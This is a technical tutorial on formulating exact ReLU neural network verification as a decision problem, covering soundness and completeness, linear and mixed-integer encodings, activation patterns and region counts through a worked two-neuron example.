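# Formulating exact neural network verification as a decision problem

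## The question a verifier answers

Neural network verification applies formal methods, the mathematical study of whether computer systems meet their specifications, to trained networks. A verifier takes a network and a precisely stated property and tries to establish whether the property holds for every input in a given region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. Exact verification requires a correct yes or no answer. Much of the field's work goes back to 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues checked properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Researchers have run a yearly competition between verifiers since 2020.

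A verifier checks whether a network meets a specific requirement, which is a narrower question than whether the network is correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts from Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program computes the factorial function. Turing could prove this because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition for "picture of a cat", which is why people train networks to recognize one. They can still write down partial requirements, such as that a slightly brighter photograph keeps its label or that a robot's speed stays under a limit.

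### The network and the property

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer as the function x ↦ f(Ax + b), where the matrix A holds the weights, the vector b holds the biases and f is the activation function. In a ReLU network, every f is either ReLU or the identity, which returns its input unchanged and mostly appears in the last layer.

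Bollig takes the weights and biases to be rational numbers, as do Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. This is not a restriction in practice, since every finite floating-point number is rational. It also gives the network a finite description, so an algorithm can take it as input. The inputs x, however, range over all real numbers in the region.

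A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show most of what matters:

N(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Let the input region be the box [0,1]². At (1, 0) the ReLUs give 1 and 0, and the output is 2. At (1, 1) they give 0 and 1, and the output is 1. The output never exceeds 2 in the box. Because x1 is at most 1, the first ReLU is at most 1 − x2 and the second at most x2, so the output is at most 2(1 − x2) + x2 = 2 − x2 ≤ 2.

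A property of N might be that for every x, if x is in [0,1]², then N(x) ≤ 2.5. Properties in this field generally have the form "for every x, if x meets the precondition, then N(x) meets the postcondition". The precondition defines which inputs count, and the postcondition defines which outputs are acceptable. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the same thing with sets, as "x in X implies f(x) in Y". One of the aircraft properties in Albarghouthi's textbook has the precondition that the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500, in a system that picks the action with the lowest score.

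Because the property is an "if" statement, it puts no limit on outputs outside the region. For example, N(2, 0) = 5 does not violate the property, because (2, 0) is not in the box. The property is also true when no input meets the precondition, so if somebody mistypes a bound and asks for x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 0, the verifier will report that the property holds.

Testing also compares outputs with a requirement, but one input at a time. Liu and colleagues point out that the input space is effectively infinite, so testing can't cover it, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail elsewhere. For example, the claim that N never exceeds 1.9 on the box is false, but the inputs that refute it form a sliver at the corner (1, 0) with about 0.19 per cent of the box's area. A thousand random inputs all miss the sliver about 15 per cent of the time. For the claim "at most 1.99", also false,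 the sliver is a hundred times smaller, and a thousand random inputs all miss it 98 per cent of the time. Testing the four corners would be enough to refute both claims, because N has positive output weights and therefore peaks at a corner of the box. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights, so their peaks can lie anywhere.

### A true property that simple bounds cannot prove

Bounding each ReLU separately covers all the inputs at once with little computation. On the box, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The network's output is therefore at most 2·1 + 1 = 3.

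This argument is valid for every input, and it proves "at most 3". It does not prove "at most 2.5", although the output always stays well below 2.5. The first ReLU reaches 1 only where x2 = 0, and the second only where x2 = 1, but the method treats them separately and so ignores that they share an input. Liu and colleagues call the result an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. If such a set extends past the limit, the result is inconclusive, because the excess may come from the network or from the approximation.

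One cut is enough to prove the property. It divides the box into a lower half with x2 ≤ 1/2 and an upper half with x2 ≥ 1/2, and the separate bounds are repeated on each. In the lower half the ReLUs are at most 1 and 1/2, which gives a bound of 2.5. In the upper half they are at most 1/2 and 1, which gives 2. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe this kind of repeated division, with quickly computed bounds on the pieces, as the basic idea of a family of verifiers called branch and bound.

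However, cutting the box cannot prove every true bound. Cutting it into horizontal strips of height t proves that the output is at most 2 + t, so a thousand strips prove a bound of 2.001. The output is at most 2, but no finite number of boxes can prove this, because some box of positive height t always contains the corner (1, 0), and the separate bounds on that box add up to 2 + t. An exact method has to split instead on whether each ReLU is on or off.

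### Sound, complete, decidable

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", or it can run without returning anything. It is *sound* if every "holds" or "violated" it returns is correct. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it returns one of these two verdicts for every question in the class it handles.

| Verdict | The property is true | The property is false |
|---|---|---|
| "holds" | correct | wrong: the verifier is not sound |
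| "violated" | wrong: the verifier is not sound | correct |
| "unknown", or never any verdict | the verifier is not complete | the verifier is not complete |

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "holds" is complete because it always gives a definite verdict. The scoring rules of the yearly competition reflect this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct verdict, none for "unknown", and a 150-point penalty for a wrong verdict. The always-unknown program would score zero, and a program that guesses would need fifteen correct verdicts to offset each wrong one. A timeout also scores zero, so a complete verifier gets no credit for a verdict it would have reached after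 the time limit.

A class of questions is *decidable* if some algorithm halts on every question in it with the right answer. A verifier that is both sound and complete for a class is such an algorithm. Bollig proves decidability for ReLU networks with properties in linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities over the real numbers combined using "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. "At most 2.5 on the box" is one such property. The theorem guarantees an answer but doesn't establish how long it takes to compute.

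Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently, which can mislead readers. Isac and colleagues define a verifier as sound if its answers are always correct and as complete if it always terminates. Their verifiers search for a violation and answer either "satisfiable" (some input breaks the property) or "unsatisfiable" (none does). The definition works as long as there is no third answer. Szász and colleagues allow "true", "false" and "unknown", and they define both terms by the verdict "true" alone. A verifier is sound if every property it calls true is true, and complete if it calls every true property true. Under this definition, a wrong "false" counts against completeness but not soundness. Liu and colleagues also define soundness by the positive verdict, which they call "holds". For them, completeness requires that the verifier never returns "unknown" and that "violated" is always right,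 and a separate condition, termination, requires that it finishes.

Three simple programs show how far the labels drift apart:

| Program | Definitions above | Isac and colleagues | Szász and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unknown" | sound, not complete | sound and complete, if read literally | sound, not complete | sound, not complete |
| Bounds each ReLU separately; answers "violated" if the bound is over the limit | not sound, complete | not sound, complete | sound, not complete | sound, not complete |
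| Searches for a counterexample; answers "holds" if it finds none | not sound, complete | not sound, complete | not sound, complete | not sound, complete |

The program that bounds each ReLU separately wrongly answers "violated" for the property "at most 2.5", yet two of the four definitions still count it as sound. All four agree on the counterexample search. As Szász and colleagues point out, the search finds no violation if none exists, so it always calls a true property true and is therefore complete, even though it is only testing.

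Albarghouthi also applies the words "sound" and "complete" to the formula that describes a network. A formula is sound if it covers every input-output pair of the network, and complete if it admits no others. By this definition, the separate bounds are a sound but incomplete description of N, since they admit an output of 3.

### Checking a verdict

A verifier can support a verdict of "violated" with a *counterexample*, which is an input that lies in the region and whose output breaks the property. For the claim "at most 1.9", it returns the input (1, 0). Anyone can work out the two weighted sums, get 2 and reject the claim without trusting the verifier. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats a counterexample as an efficient proof because one run of the network confirms it, though rounding in that run is a separate difficulty. The competition's organizers rely on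 this check because they generally do not know the true answers to their questions. When tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation and run its input through the network.

A "holds" answer has no such witness. A million runs of N would not show that the output stays at or below 2.5 everywhere, so one has to trust the verifier or have it produce a proof.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a benchmark of image classifiers from the 2023 competition on which no participant found a violation. Marabou's developers reported that their verifier had proved every property in the set, but those claims turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues built test cases with known answers. They trained 26 networks to misclassify certain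 chosen inputs while correctly classifying the nearby inputs that attack programs tend to find, and they discarded any case in which a stronger attack still found the planted input. That left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that answers "holds" on any of these cases is wrong, and the set exposed bugs in three leading tools: Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. A verifier that makes no errors on the set may still be unsound, since the cases are only a sample.

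The alternative is a proof that somebody else can check. The inequality N(x1, x2) ≤ 2 − x2 is a small example, because a reader can confirm each step without knowing how anyone found it. For larger networks, Marabou can produce a *proof certificate* in the form of a tree. Each branching splits the problem into cases, and each leaf holds numbers showing that the linear constraints of its case contradict one another, so no violation can occur there. A separate and much simpler program, the proof checker, goes through the tree. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that one then need only verify the checker, not the verifier, which is a large program tuned for speed. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), directly verifying a mature verifier would be close to infeasible, but a first checker with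 a formal correctness proof already exists.

A proof that no counterexample exists can be very large for hard problems. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that the size of Marabou's proof tree depends heavily on the number of case distinctions, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. By contrast, a counterexample is a single input, however long it took to find.

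## Writing a ReLU network as linear constraints with choices

To reason about all inputs in a region at once, a verifier needs the network in a form that it can combine with the region and the property. Linear constraints and either-or choices are enough to express a ReLU network this way. A linear constraint is an equation or inequality that only adds variables and multiplies them by fixed numbers, such as y = 2·h1 + h2. A neuron's weighted sum already has this form. ReLU does not, because its graph bends at zero, but it is a straight line on each side.

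The encoding gives each neuron two variables, z for the weighted sum (including the bias) and h for the output. If the neuron has inputs x1 to xm, weights a1 to am and bias b, its constraints are:

z = a1·x1 + … + am·xm + b

(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z)

Logicians call the either-or constraint a disjunction. A neuron whose activation function is the identity needs only the equation. Bollig encodes ReLU layers this way in his lecture notes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett et al., 2017) uses the same pair of variables, calling z "backward-facing" because it connects the neuron to the layer before it and h "forward-facing" because it connects the neuron to the layer after it.

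The worked example N(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) becomes five constraints on seven variables:

| Part of the network | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of neuron 1 | z1 = x1 − x2 |
| ReLU of neuron 1 | (z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 > 0 and h1 = z1) |
| Weighted sum of neuron 2 | z2 = x1 + x2 − 1 |
| ReLU of neuron 2 | (z2 ≤ 0 and h2 = 0) or (z2 > 0 and h2 = z2) |
| Output | y = 2·h1 + h2 |

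For the input (1, 0.5), the values z1 = z2 = 0.5, h1 = h2 = 0.5 and y = 1.5 satisfy all five. If we change h1 to 0.6, neither side of its choice holds, since h1 is neither 0 nor equal to z1.

Running a network computes y from x. The constraints have no such order, so a solver can fix any of the variables and look for the rest. For example, adding y = 2 and the box constraints 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 leaves (1, 0) as the only possible input. Replacing y = 2 with y > 2.5 leaves no solution, which is equivalent to the property "at most 2.5 on the box".

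### Why the encoding is exact

The encoding is exact if, for every input r and every possible output s, the network maps r to s precisely when some values of the intermediate variables satisfy the constraints together with x = r and y = s. Bollig proves that it is exact by induction on the number of layers, starting from a single layer.

When a layer's input is fixed, each neuron's equation forces z to equal the neuron's weighted sum. Exactly one of z ≤ 0 and z > 0 holds, so only one side of the choice is available. If z ≤ 0, then h must be 0, and if z > 0, then h must be z. In both cases h = ReLU(z), so the constraints admit exactly one value of h, the one the neuron computes. The neurons of a layer share their inputs, but each has its own z and h, so the argument applies to each separately. In a layer with the identity function, the equation alone determines the output.

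Now suppose that the claim holds for all networks with ℓ layers, and take a network with ℓ + 1 layers. Let A be the part made of the first ℓ layers, and B the last layer. The constraints for the whole network are the constraints for A, with input x and output p, together with the constraints for B, with input p and output y. The vector p holds the values that pass from A to B. The proof has to go in both directions:

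- Suppose the network maps r to s. Let p be A(r), so that B(p) = s. By assumption r and p satisfy the constraints for A, and by the single-layer case p and s satisfy those for B. All the constraints therefore have a solution.
- Suppose some p satisfies both sets of constraints for input r and output s. By assumption the constraints for A admit only one output for r, so p = A(r). By the single-layer case s = B(p). Hence s = B(A(r)), which is the network's output.

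By the same argument, each input has exactly one solution, which lists every weighted sum and every neuron's output when the network runs on that input. A solver that finds a solution has therefore found an actual input and the network's full calculation on it. If the solver proves that there is no solution, that result covers every input. In the terms Albarghouthi uses for formulas, the encoding is sound and complete.

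Because the encoding is exact, we can also use it to correct an informal description of a network. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input v and two ReLUs, whose weighted sums are v and −v and whose output is h1 + h2. This network computes the absolute value of v. For v = −1, for example, the constraints give h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so the output is 1. Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input, which is true on the interval from 0 to 1, the input range in their example, but not for negative v.

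### The size of the system

A layer with m inputs and n ReLU neurons adds n equations, each with m weights and a bias, and n choices of fixed length. The whole system therefore contains each of the network's weights and biases once, plus a constant amount of text per neuron. Albarghouthi describes a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and notes that the encoding's size grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The encoding of one such network has 300 weighted sums, 300 choices and 600 variables besides the inputs and outputs.

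The induction shows why the formula grows linearly. Each new layer adds its own constraints, and the formula for the earlier layers appears once, unchanged. Bollig uses this to translate any property in his specification language for ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic in polynomial time.

The intermediate variables keep the encoding of a deep network small. Replacing each h with the expression it stands for would leave only inputs and outputs. This does no harm in a network with a single hidden layer, and the formula for N itself has no intermediate variables. In a deep network, however, each neuron uses all the outputs of the previous layer, so each substitution copies all of their expressions. The collision-avoidance networks have six hidden layers with an average of 50 ReLUs each. With 50 in every layer, one output written out in full would contain 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, copies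 of first-layer ReLUs.

A smaller example shows that this growth can be unavoidable. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) studies the "hat" function g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g s times gives a zigzag with 2ˢ straight pieces. With intermediate variables, 20 applications need 40 sums and 40 choices. Without them, every substitution doubles the number of times x appears, because x appears twice in g, so the expression for 20 applications contains x 1,048,576 times.

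No shorter formula exists that uses only linear inequalities in x and y. Each of the 2²⁰ pieces lies on a different line. A linear inequality changes from true to false only at its boundary line, so a formula can separate the points of a piece from their neighbours only if one of its inequalities has that piece's line as its boundary. The formula must therefore contain over a million inequalities.

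The same thing happens with Zhang and Bölcskei's own formulas, which belong to a logic with truth values from 0 to 1. Their formula for one hat contains x four times, so repeatedly substituting it into itself gives a length of 4ˢ. The formulas they get from an older method, which starts from the list of straight pieces, are longer and grow at least as fast as 8ˢ.

Tseitin's transformation gives new names to the parts of a logical formula so that rewriting it into a standard form doesn't make it exponentially longer. Albarghouthi compares this to the way programmers avoid the same problem by storing a result in a temporary variable and reusing it.

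The variables z matter less than the variables h, because an encoding can replace each z with its neuron's weighted sum, which makes the system at most a few times longer.

### Equivalent ways to write the choice

Authors write the relation h = ReLU(z) in several ways. The forms in this table all admit exactly the same pairs of z and h:

| Form | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Two cases | (z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z) |
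| Overlapping cases | (z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z) |
| Two implications | if z > 0 then h = z; if z ≤ 0 then h = 0 |
| Product | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h·(h − z) = 0 |

The overlapping cases differ from the two cases only at z = 0, where both apply and both give h = 0. They are useful because they contain no strict inequalities, and standard algorithms for linear constraints are simplest without them. When Katz and colleagues' solver splits on a ReLU, it sets either the lower or the upper bound of z to 0, which is equivalent to using the overlapping cases.

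Albarghouthi uses the two implications. They extend to any piecewise-linear function, with one "if" statement for each piece. For example, a clipped ReLU, which stops rising at some maximum M, has three pieces.

Isac and colleagues use a pair of if-and-only-if statements: h = z if and only if z > 0, and h = 0 if and only if z ≤ 0. The pair is equivalent to the implications except at z = 0, where no value of h satisfies both statements. The second statement requires h = 0, but then h = z, which the first statement allows only if z > 0. The system therefore excludes every input that gives some neuron a weighted sum of exactly 0.

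In the worked example, this removes the input (1, 0), because the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 1 is 0 there. That is the only input in the box at which N reaches 2. The property that the output always stays strictly below 2 is therefore false, but the constraints for a violation, with y ≥ 2, would have no solution, and a verifier would report that the property holds. Replacing "z > 0" with "z ≥ 0" fixes the pair. The slip does not affect Isac and colleagues' theorem, which only requires that some formula in real arithmetic defines ReLU.

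The product form contains no "or". *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains why it is equivalent. The equation h·(h − z) = 0 means that h is 0 or z. The inequalities mean that h is at least as large as both, so h is the larger of the two, max(0, z). Without the equation, h could also be any number above ReLU(z). At (1, 0), h2 could be 5, and the constraints would admit an output of 7.

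However, the product multiplies variables together, so the constraints are no longer linear. Albarghouthi notes that the best known algorithms for general polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case, so he keeps to the linear form. Raghunathan and colleagues instead replaced each product of variables with a new variable and loosened the link between the two, which gives an easier problem whose answer is an upper bound on the true one. They tested this on two ReLUs that take the sum and the difference of two inputs, much like those in N. The method gave a tighter bound than enclosing each ReLU separately because it considers both together. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the same product form.

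Katz and colleagues instead leave the choice implicit by adding ReLU(z, h) to linear arithmetic as a basic relation, true when h = max(0, z). A network is then a list of constraints joined by "and". The relation still has two cases, but their solver can delay splitting on them and often doesn't need to split at all.

### Using a yes/no variable

Many solvers accept linear constraints in which some variables may only take whole-number values, a format called mixed-integer linear programming. It has no "or", but a variable d that is either 0 or 1 can take its place if one knows numbers L and U, with L < 0 < U, such that z always lies between L and U. The constraints are:

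h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·d, h ≤ z − L·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If d = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. In each case the other upper limit on h has no effect, because z lies between L and U. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes this system as an exact formulation of the network.

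For N on the box, the earlier bounds of −1 and 1 on the weighted sums serve as L and U for both neurons. In deeper networks, one can calculate bounds layer by layer, starting from the input region, as in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024). If the bounds show that z never changes sign, the neuron needs no choice. For example, on the smaller box where x1 ≤ 1/4 and x2 ≤ 1/2, the sum x1 + x2 − 1 is at most −1/4, so h2 = 0 everywhere on that box.

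The bounds have to be correct. Setting U = 0.5 for z1 would exclude every input with x1 − x2 > 0.5, and a verifier would wrongly prove that N never exceeds 1.5. Bounds that are too wide keep the system exact but can make it harder to solve. Solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For N on the box, this gives an upper bound on the output of 2.5 if L = −1 and U = 1, but 16 if L = −10 and U = 10. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that these constants grow quickly with depth, partly because ReLU has no upper limit.

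If the input region is unbounded, finite L and U may not exist. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) therefore assumes that every input has finite lower and upper bounds, and notes that this is natural in verification. The two cases do not contain L or U, so they still describe N exactly on the whole plane.

The number of variables also depends on how the constraints are written. *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (2025) compares two mixed-integer encodings. One has an auxiliary variable for each hidden neuron, and the other omits that variable and one constraint per neuron. Both grow in proportion to the number of neurons and need a yes/no variable for each hidden neuron.

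## Why finitely many activation patterns settle the question

The encoding of a ReLU network is linear except for one either-or choice per neuron. Once all the choices are made, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming can determine whether they have a solution. Linear programming finds a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, or one that also maximizes a linear expression, in polynomial time. A network with n ReLUs allows 2ⁿ combinations of choices, so finitely many linear programs cover infinitely many inputs. For N on the box [0,1]², there are four linear programs.

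### One linear formula per pattern

An *activation pattern* records which ReLUs are on and which are off. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) defines it as the set of neurons with a positive output in each layer.

A ReLU that is on outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and one that is off outputs 0. For a fixed pattern, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each ReLU of a layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. On input u, the layer then computes D(Au + b) instead of ReLU(Au + b). If the layers before it compute u = Mx + c, its output is DAMx + D(Ac + b), which is again a fixed matrix times x plus a constant. By induction on the layers, the whole network computes a function of this form.

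The formula holds only for inputs that produce the pattern. Each ReLU's input z must satisfy z ≥ 0 if the ReLU is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off. Under the pattern, z is a linear expression in x plus a constant, so n ReLUs give n linear inequalities. The inputs x that satisfy all of them form a convex region with flat sides.

In the worked example, the first ReLU switches on the diagonal x1 = x2 and the second on the other diagonal, x1 + x2 = 1. The diagonals cut the box into four triangles that meet at the centre (1/2, 1/2):

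| Pattern | Triangle | Formula for the output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | right | 3x1 − x2 − 1 | 2, at (1, 0) |
| Only the first on | bottom | 2x1 − 2x2 | 2, at (1, 0) |
| Only the second on | top | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1, at (1, 1) |
| Both off | left | 0 | 0, everywhere |

A linear expression on a triangle is largest at a corner, so you can check the last column by comparing the expression's values at the three corners of each triangle. The largest output on the whole box is the largest of the four numbers, which is 2.

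### The procedure and its proof

Suppose the precondition and the output condition each consist of linear inequalities that must all hold. If either condition contains an "or", the procedure below can run once for each alternative.

1. List all 2ⁿ activation patterns.
2. For each pattern, collect the network's equations, the on or off constraints of every ReLU, the precondition and the output condition, and solve the resulting linear program.
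3. Answer "satisfiable" if any program has a solution, and return its input. Otherwise answer "unsatisfiable".

For the property "at most 2.5", the output condition is the violation y > 2.5. None of the four programs has a solution, because the output never exceeds 2 on any triangle. So the answer is "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds.

For the claim that the output is at most 1.8, the condition is y > 1.8. With both ReLUs on, the input (1, 0.1) is a solution, because the ReLUs give 0.9 and 0.1 and the output is 1.9. With only the first on, (0.95, 0) is a solution, also with output 1.9. The other two programs have no solution, but one program with a solution is enough to make the answer "satisfiable". Either input is a counterexample to the claim.

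The proof that this procedure always works has three parts:

- It halts, because the list is finite and each linear program takes finite time.
- "Satisfiable" is always correct. A solution for one pattern satisfies one side of every either-or choice, so it satisfies the full encoding. Because the encoding is exact, the solution contains a real input and the output that the network computes for it.
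- "Unsatisfiable" is always correct. Suppose some input in the region met the output condition. Running the network on it gives every neuron a weighted sum z that is either at least 0 or at most 0. Recording which of the two holds (either will do if z = 0) gives a pattern, and the values of the run solve that pattern's program. The procedure would have found a solution.

The procedure is therefore sound and complete, which proves that these queries are decidable for ReLU networks.

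Bollig's proof uses a different method and covers all of linear real arithmetic. He writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and translates a formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite strings. A standard algorithm then checks whether the machine accepts any string. This method also handles statements that alternate "for every" and "there is", such as "for every output y there is an input x with N(x) = y", which one input from one pattern cannot settle. Most verification queries are only about whether a suitable input exists, and for them the list of patterns is enough.

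The same argument works for any piecewise-linear activation function. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, record which linear piece applies at each neuron, so n neurons with k pieces each give kⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no finite list of linear pieces, so the argument does not carry over.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of ReLUs. A network that uses only the identity function has a single pattern, and Bollig notes that its query is one linear program. A network with 20 ReLUs requires at most 1,048,576 linear programs, however many inputs it has. Sälzer and Lange conclude that queries can be solved in polynomial time if the number of piecewise-linear neurons stays below a fixed bound.

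### Boundaries and strict inequalities

At (1, 0), the second weighted sum x1 + x2 − 1 is 0. Serra and colleagues count a ReLU as on only if its weighted sum is positive, which puts this input in the pattern "only the first on". Sälzer and Lange count a ReLU as on if its weighted sum is at least 0, which puts the input in "both on". The procedure above uses z ≥ 0 for on and z ≤ 0 for off, so the input belongs to both patterns.

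The verdict is the same in all three cases, because h = z and h = 0 agree when z = 0. The argument requires only that each input belong to at least one pattern. Under Isac and colleagues' pair of if-and-only-if statements, inputs with z = 0 belong to none.

The output condition, however, must stay strict. The property "at most 2" is true, and an output violates it when y > 2. If we replace this with y ≥ 2, the procedure finds (1, 0) and wrongly reports a violation. Standard linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so y > 2 has to be handled another way.

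The usual solution is a *slack variable*, an extra variable t that measures how much room an inequality leaves. The constraint becomes y ≥ 2 + t, and the program maximizes t. The strict inequality has a solution exactly when this maximum is positive. For N with both ReLUs on, the maximum is 0, so there is no violation. With a threshold of 1.8 instead of 2, the maximum is 0.2, and the point that reaches it is a counterexample. If nothing else limits t, adding the constraint t ≤ 1 guarantees that a maximum exists.

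Several strict inequalities can share one slack variable. Sälzer and Lange instead give each its own, optimize them together and require all of them to have the right sign. This can fail if optimizing them together means maximizing their sum. Suppose we want an input at which both ReLUs of N are strictly on. The two slacks are x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1, and their sum is 2x1 − 1. The sum is largest wherever x1 = 1, so a solver may return (1, 0), where the second slack is 0, even though nearby inputs turn both ReLUs on. With a shared slack, the solver maximizes the smaller of the two. The maximum is 1/2, at (1, 1/2), where both ReLUs are strictly on.

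### Why a rational counterexample exists

The procedure can return an exact counterexample even though a computer cannot represent most real numbers exactly, because any feasible linear program with rational coefficients has a rational solution.

To see why, take any solution of such a program over a bounded region. If the constraints that hold with equality do not determine every variable, the solution can move along a line that preserves those equalities until another inequality becomes an equality. After finitely many such moves, the equalities determine every variable. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so rational coefficients give a rational solution. If the region is unbounded, the line may never meet another inequality, and then the free variables can be set to 0. For a query with strict inequalities, the same argument applies to the program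 that maximizes the slack.

This relies on the constraints being linear. The equation x·x = 2 has rational coefficients and a real solution, but no rational one.

Sälzer and Lange add that any query with a solution has one whose number of digits grows at most polynomially with the length of the query. They use this to repair a gap in an earlier proof that verification is in NP. It also means that a person checking a verdict never needs an absurdly long counterexample, although real solvers often return rounded numbers.

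### How many patterns can occur

The count 2ⁿ can include patterns that no input produces. Suppose we add a third neuron, ReLU(x1 − 3/4), to N. Three ReLUs have eight patterns, but one of them, "off, off, on", cannot occur. If the first two ReLUs are off, then x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1, so x1 is at most 1/2 and the third ReLU is also off. The program for this pattern has no solution, so the procedure moves on to the next one.

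In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each ReLU switches along a line, and the patterns correspond to the regions between the lines. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) counts these regions by adding one line at a time. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, a new line crosses each of the m existing lines once. The crossings divide the new line into m + 1 pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. Starting from one region, m lines therefore give 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions.

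| ReLUs in one layer, two inputs | Regions at most | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 22 | 64 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces of dimension d − 1. A theorem by Thomas Zaslavsky from 1975 gives the maximum for n of them:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) notes that the hyperplanes reach this number exactly when they are in general position, meaning that small shifts do not change the number of regions. Restricting the inputs to a box does not lower the maximum. According to *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020), one can shift and scale the hyperplanes until all the regions appear inside the box.

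If the hyperplanes are not in general position, there are fewer regions, but a pattern without a region can still have a feasible linear program. For example, replacing the third neuron with ReLU(x1 − 1/2) makes all three lines pass through the centre of the box, which leaves six regions. All eight linear programs are still feasible without an output condition, because every weighted sum is 0 at the centre, which satisfies both z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. The two patterns without a region contain only this point, which also belongs to the other six.

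The formula helps only if the network has few inputs. If d is at least n, the sum equals 2ⁿ. An image classifier with 784 input pixels could therefore realize every combination of 784 ReLUs in its first layer. Even then, restricting the inputs to a small region can reduce the number of patterns. On the part of the box where x1 ≤ 1/4 and 3/8 ≤ x2 ≤ 1/2, both ReLUs of N are off, so one program is enough. Katz and colleagues describe earlier work that considered only regions small enough for every ReLU to keep its state. This makes the problem easy, but the result does not cover inputs outside those regions.

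In deeper networks, the boundaries can bend. Serra and colleagues give an example with one input x, where the neurons h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x) feed a third neuron, ReLU(4h1 + 2h2 − 3). The third neuron switches at both x = −1/2 and x = 1/2 because its weighted sum changes slope at 0. The network has five activation patterns, while three ReLUs in a single layer could produce at most four on the same input.

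Within one region of the earlier layers, the weighted sums of the next layer are linear expressions in x, so its boundaries there are flat and the formula for one layer applies. Multiplying the maxima of the layers gives a bound for the whole network. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so one layer of 50 ReLUs can divide a region into at most 2,369,936 parts, and six such layers allow at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ patterns. This is far fewer than the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of 300 ReLUs, but still far too many to list.

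Serra and colleagues prove a tighter bound by using the fact that a layer with few active neurons maps its inputs into fewer dimensions, so later layers can divide them in fewer ways. For a network with two inputs and three layers of two ReLUs, the product of the layers' maxima is 64, which is also the number of all combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Their formula gives 30, and the network they draw has 20 regions. They also used a mixed-integer encoding to count the exact number of regions in small trained digit classifiers. Researchers usually use such counts to compare how complex a function different architectures can express. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) treats the expected number of regions during training as a separate question from the maximum.

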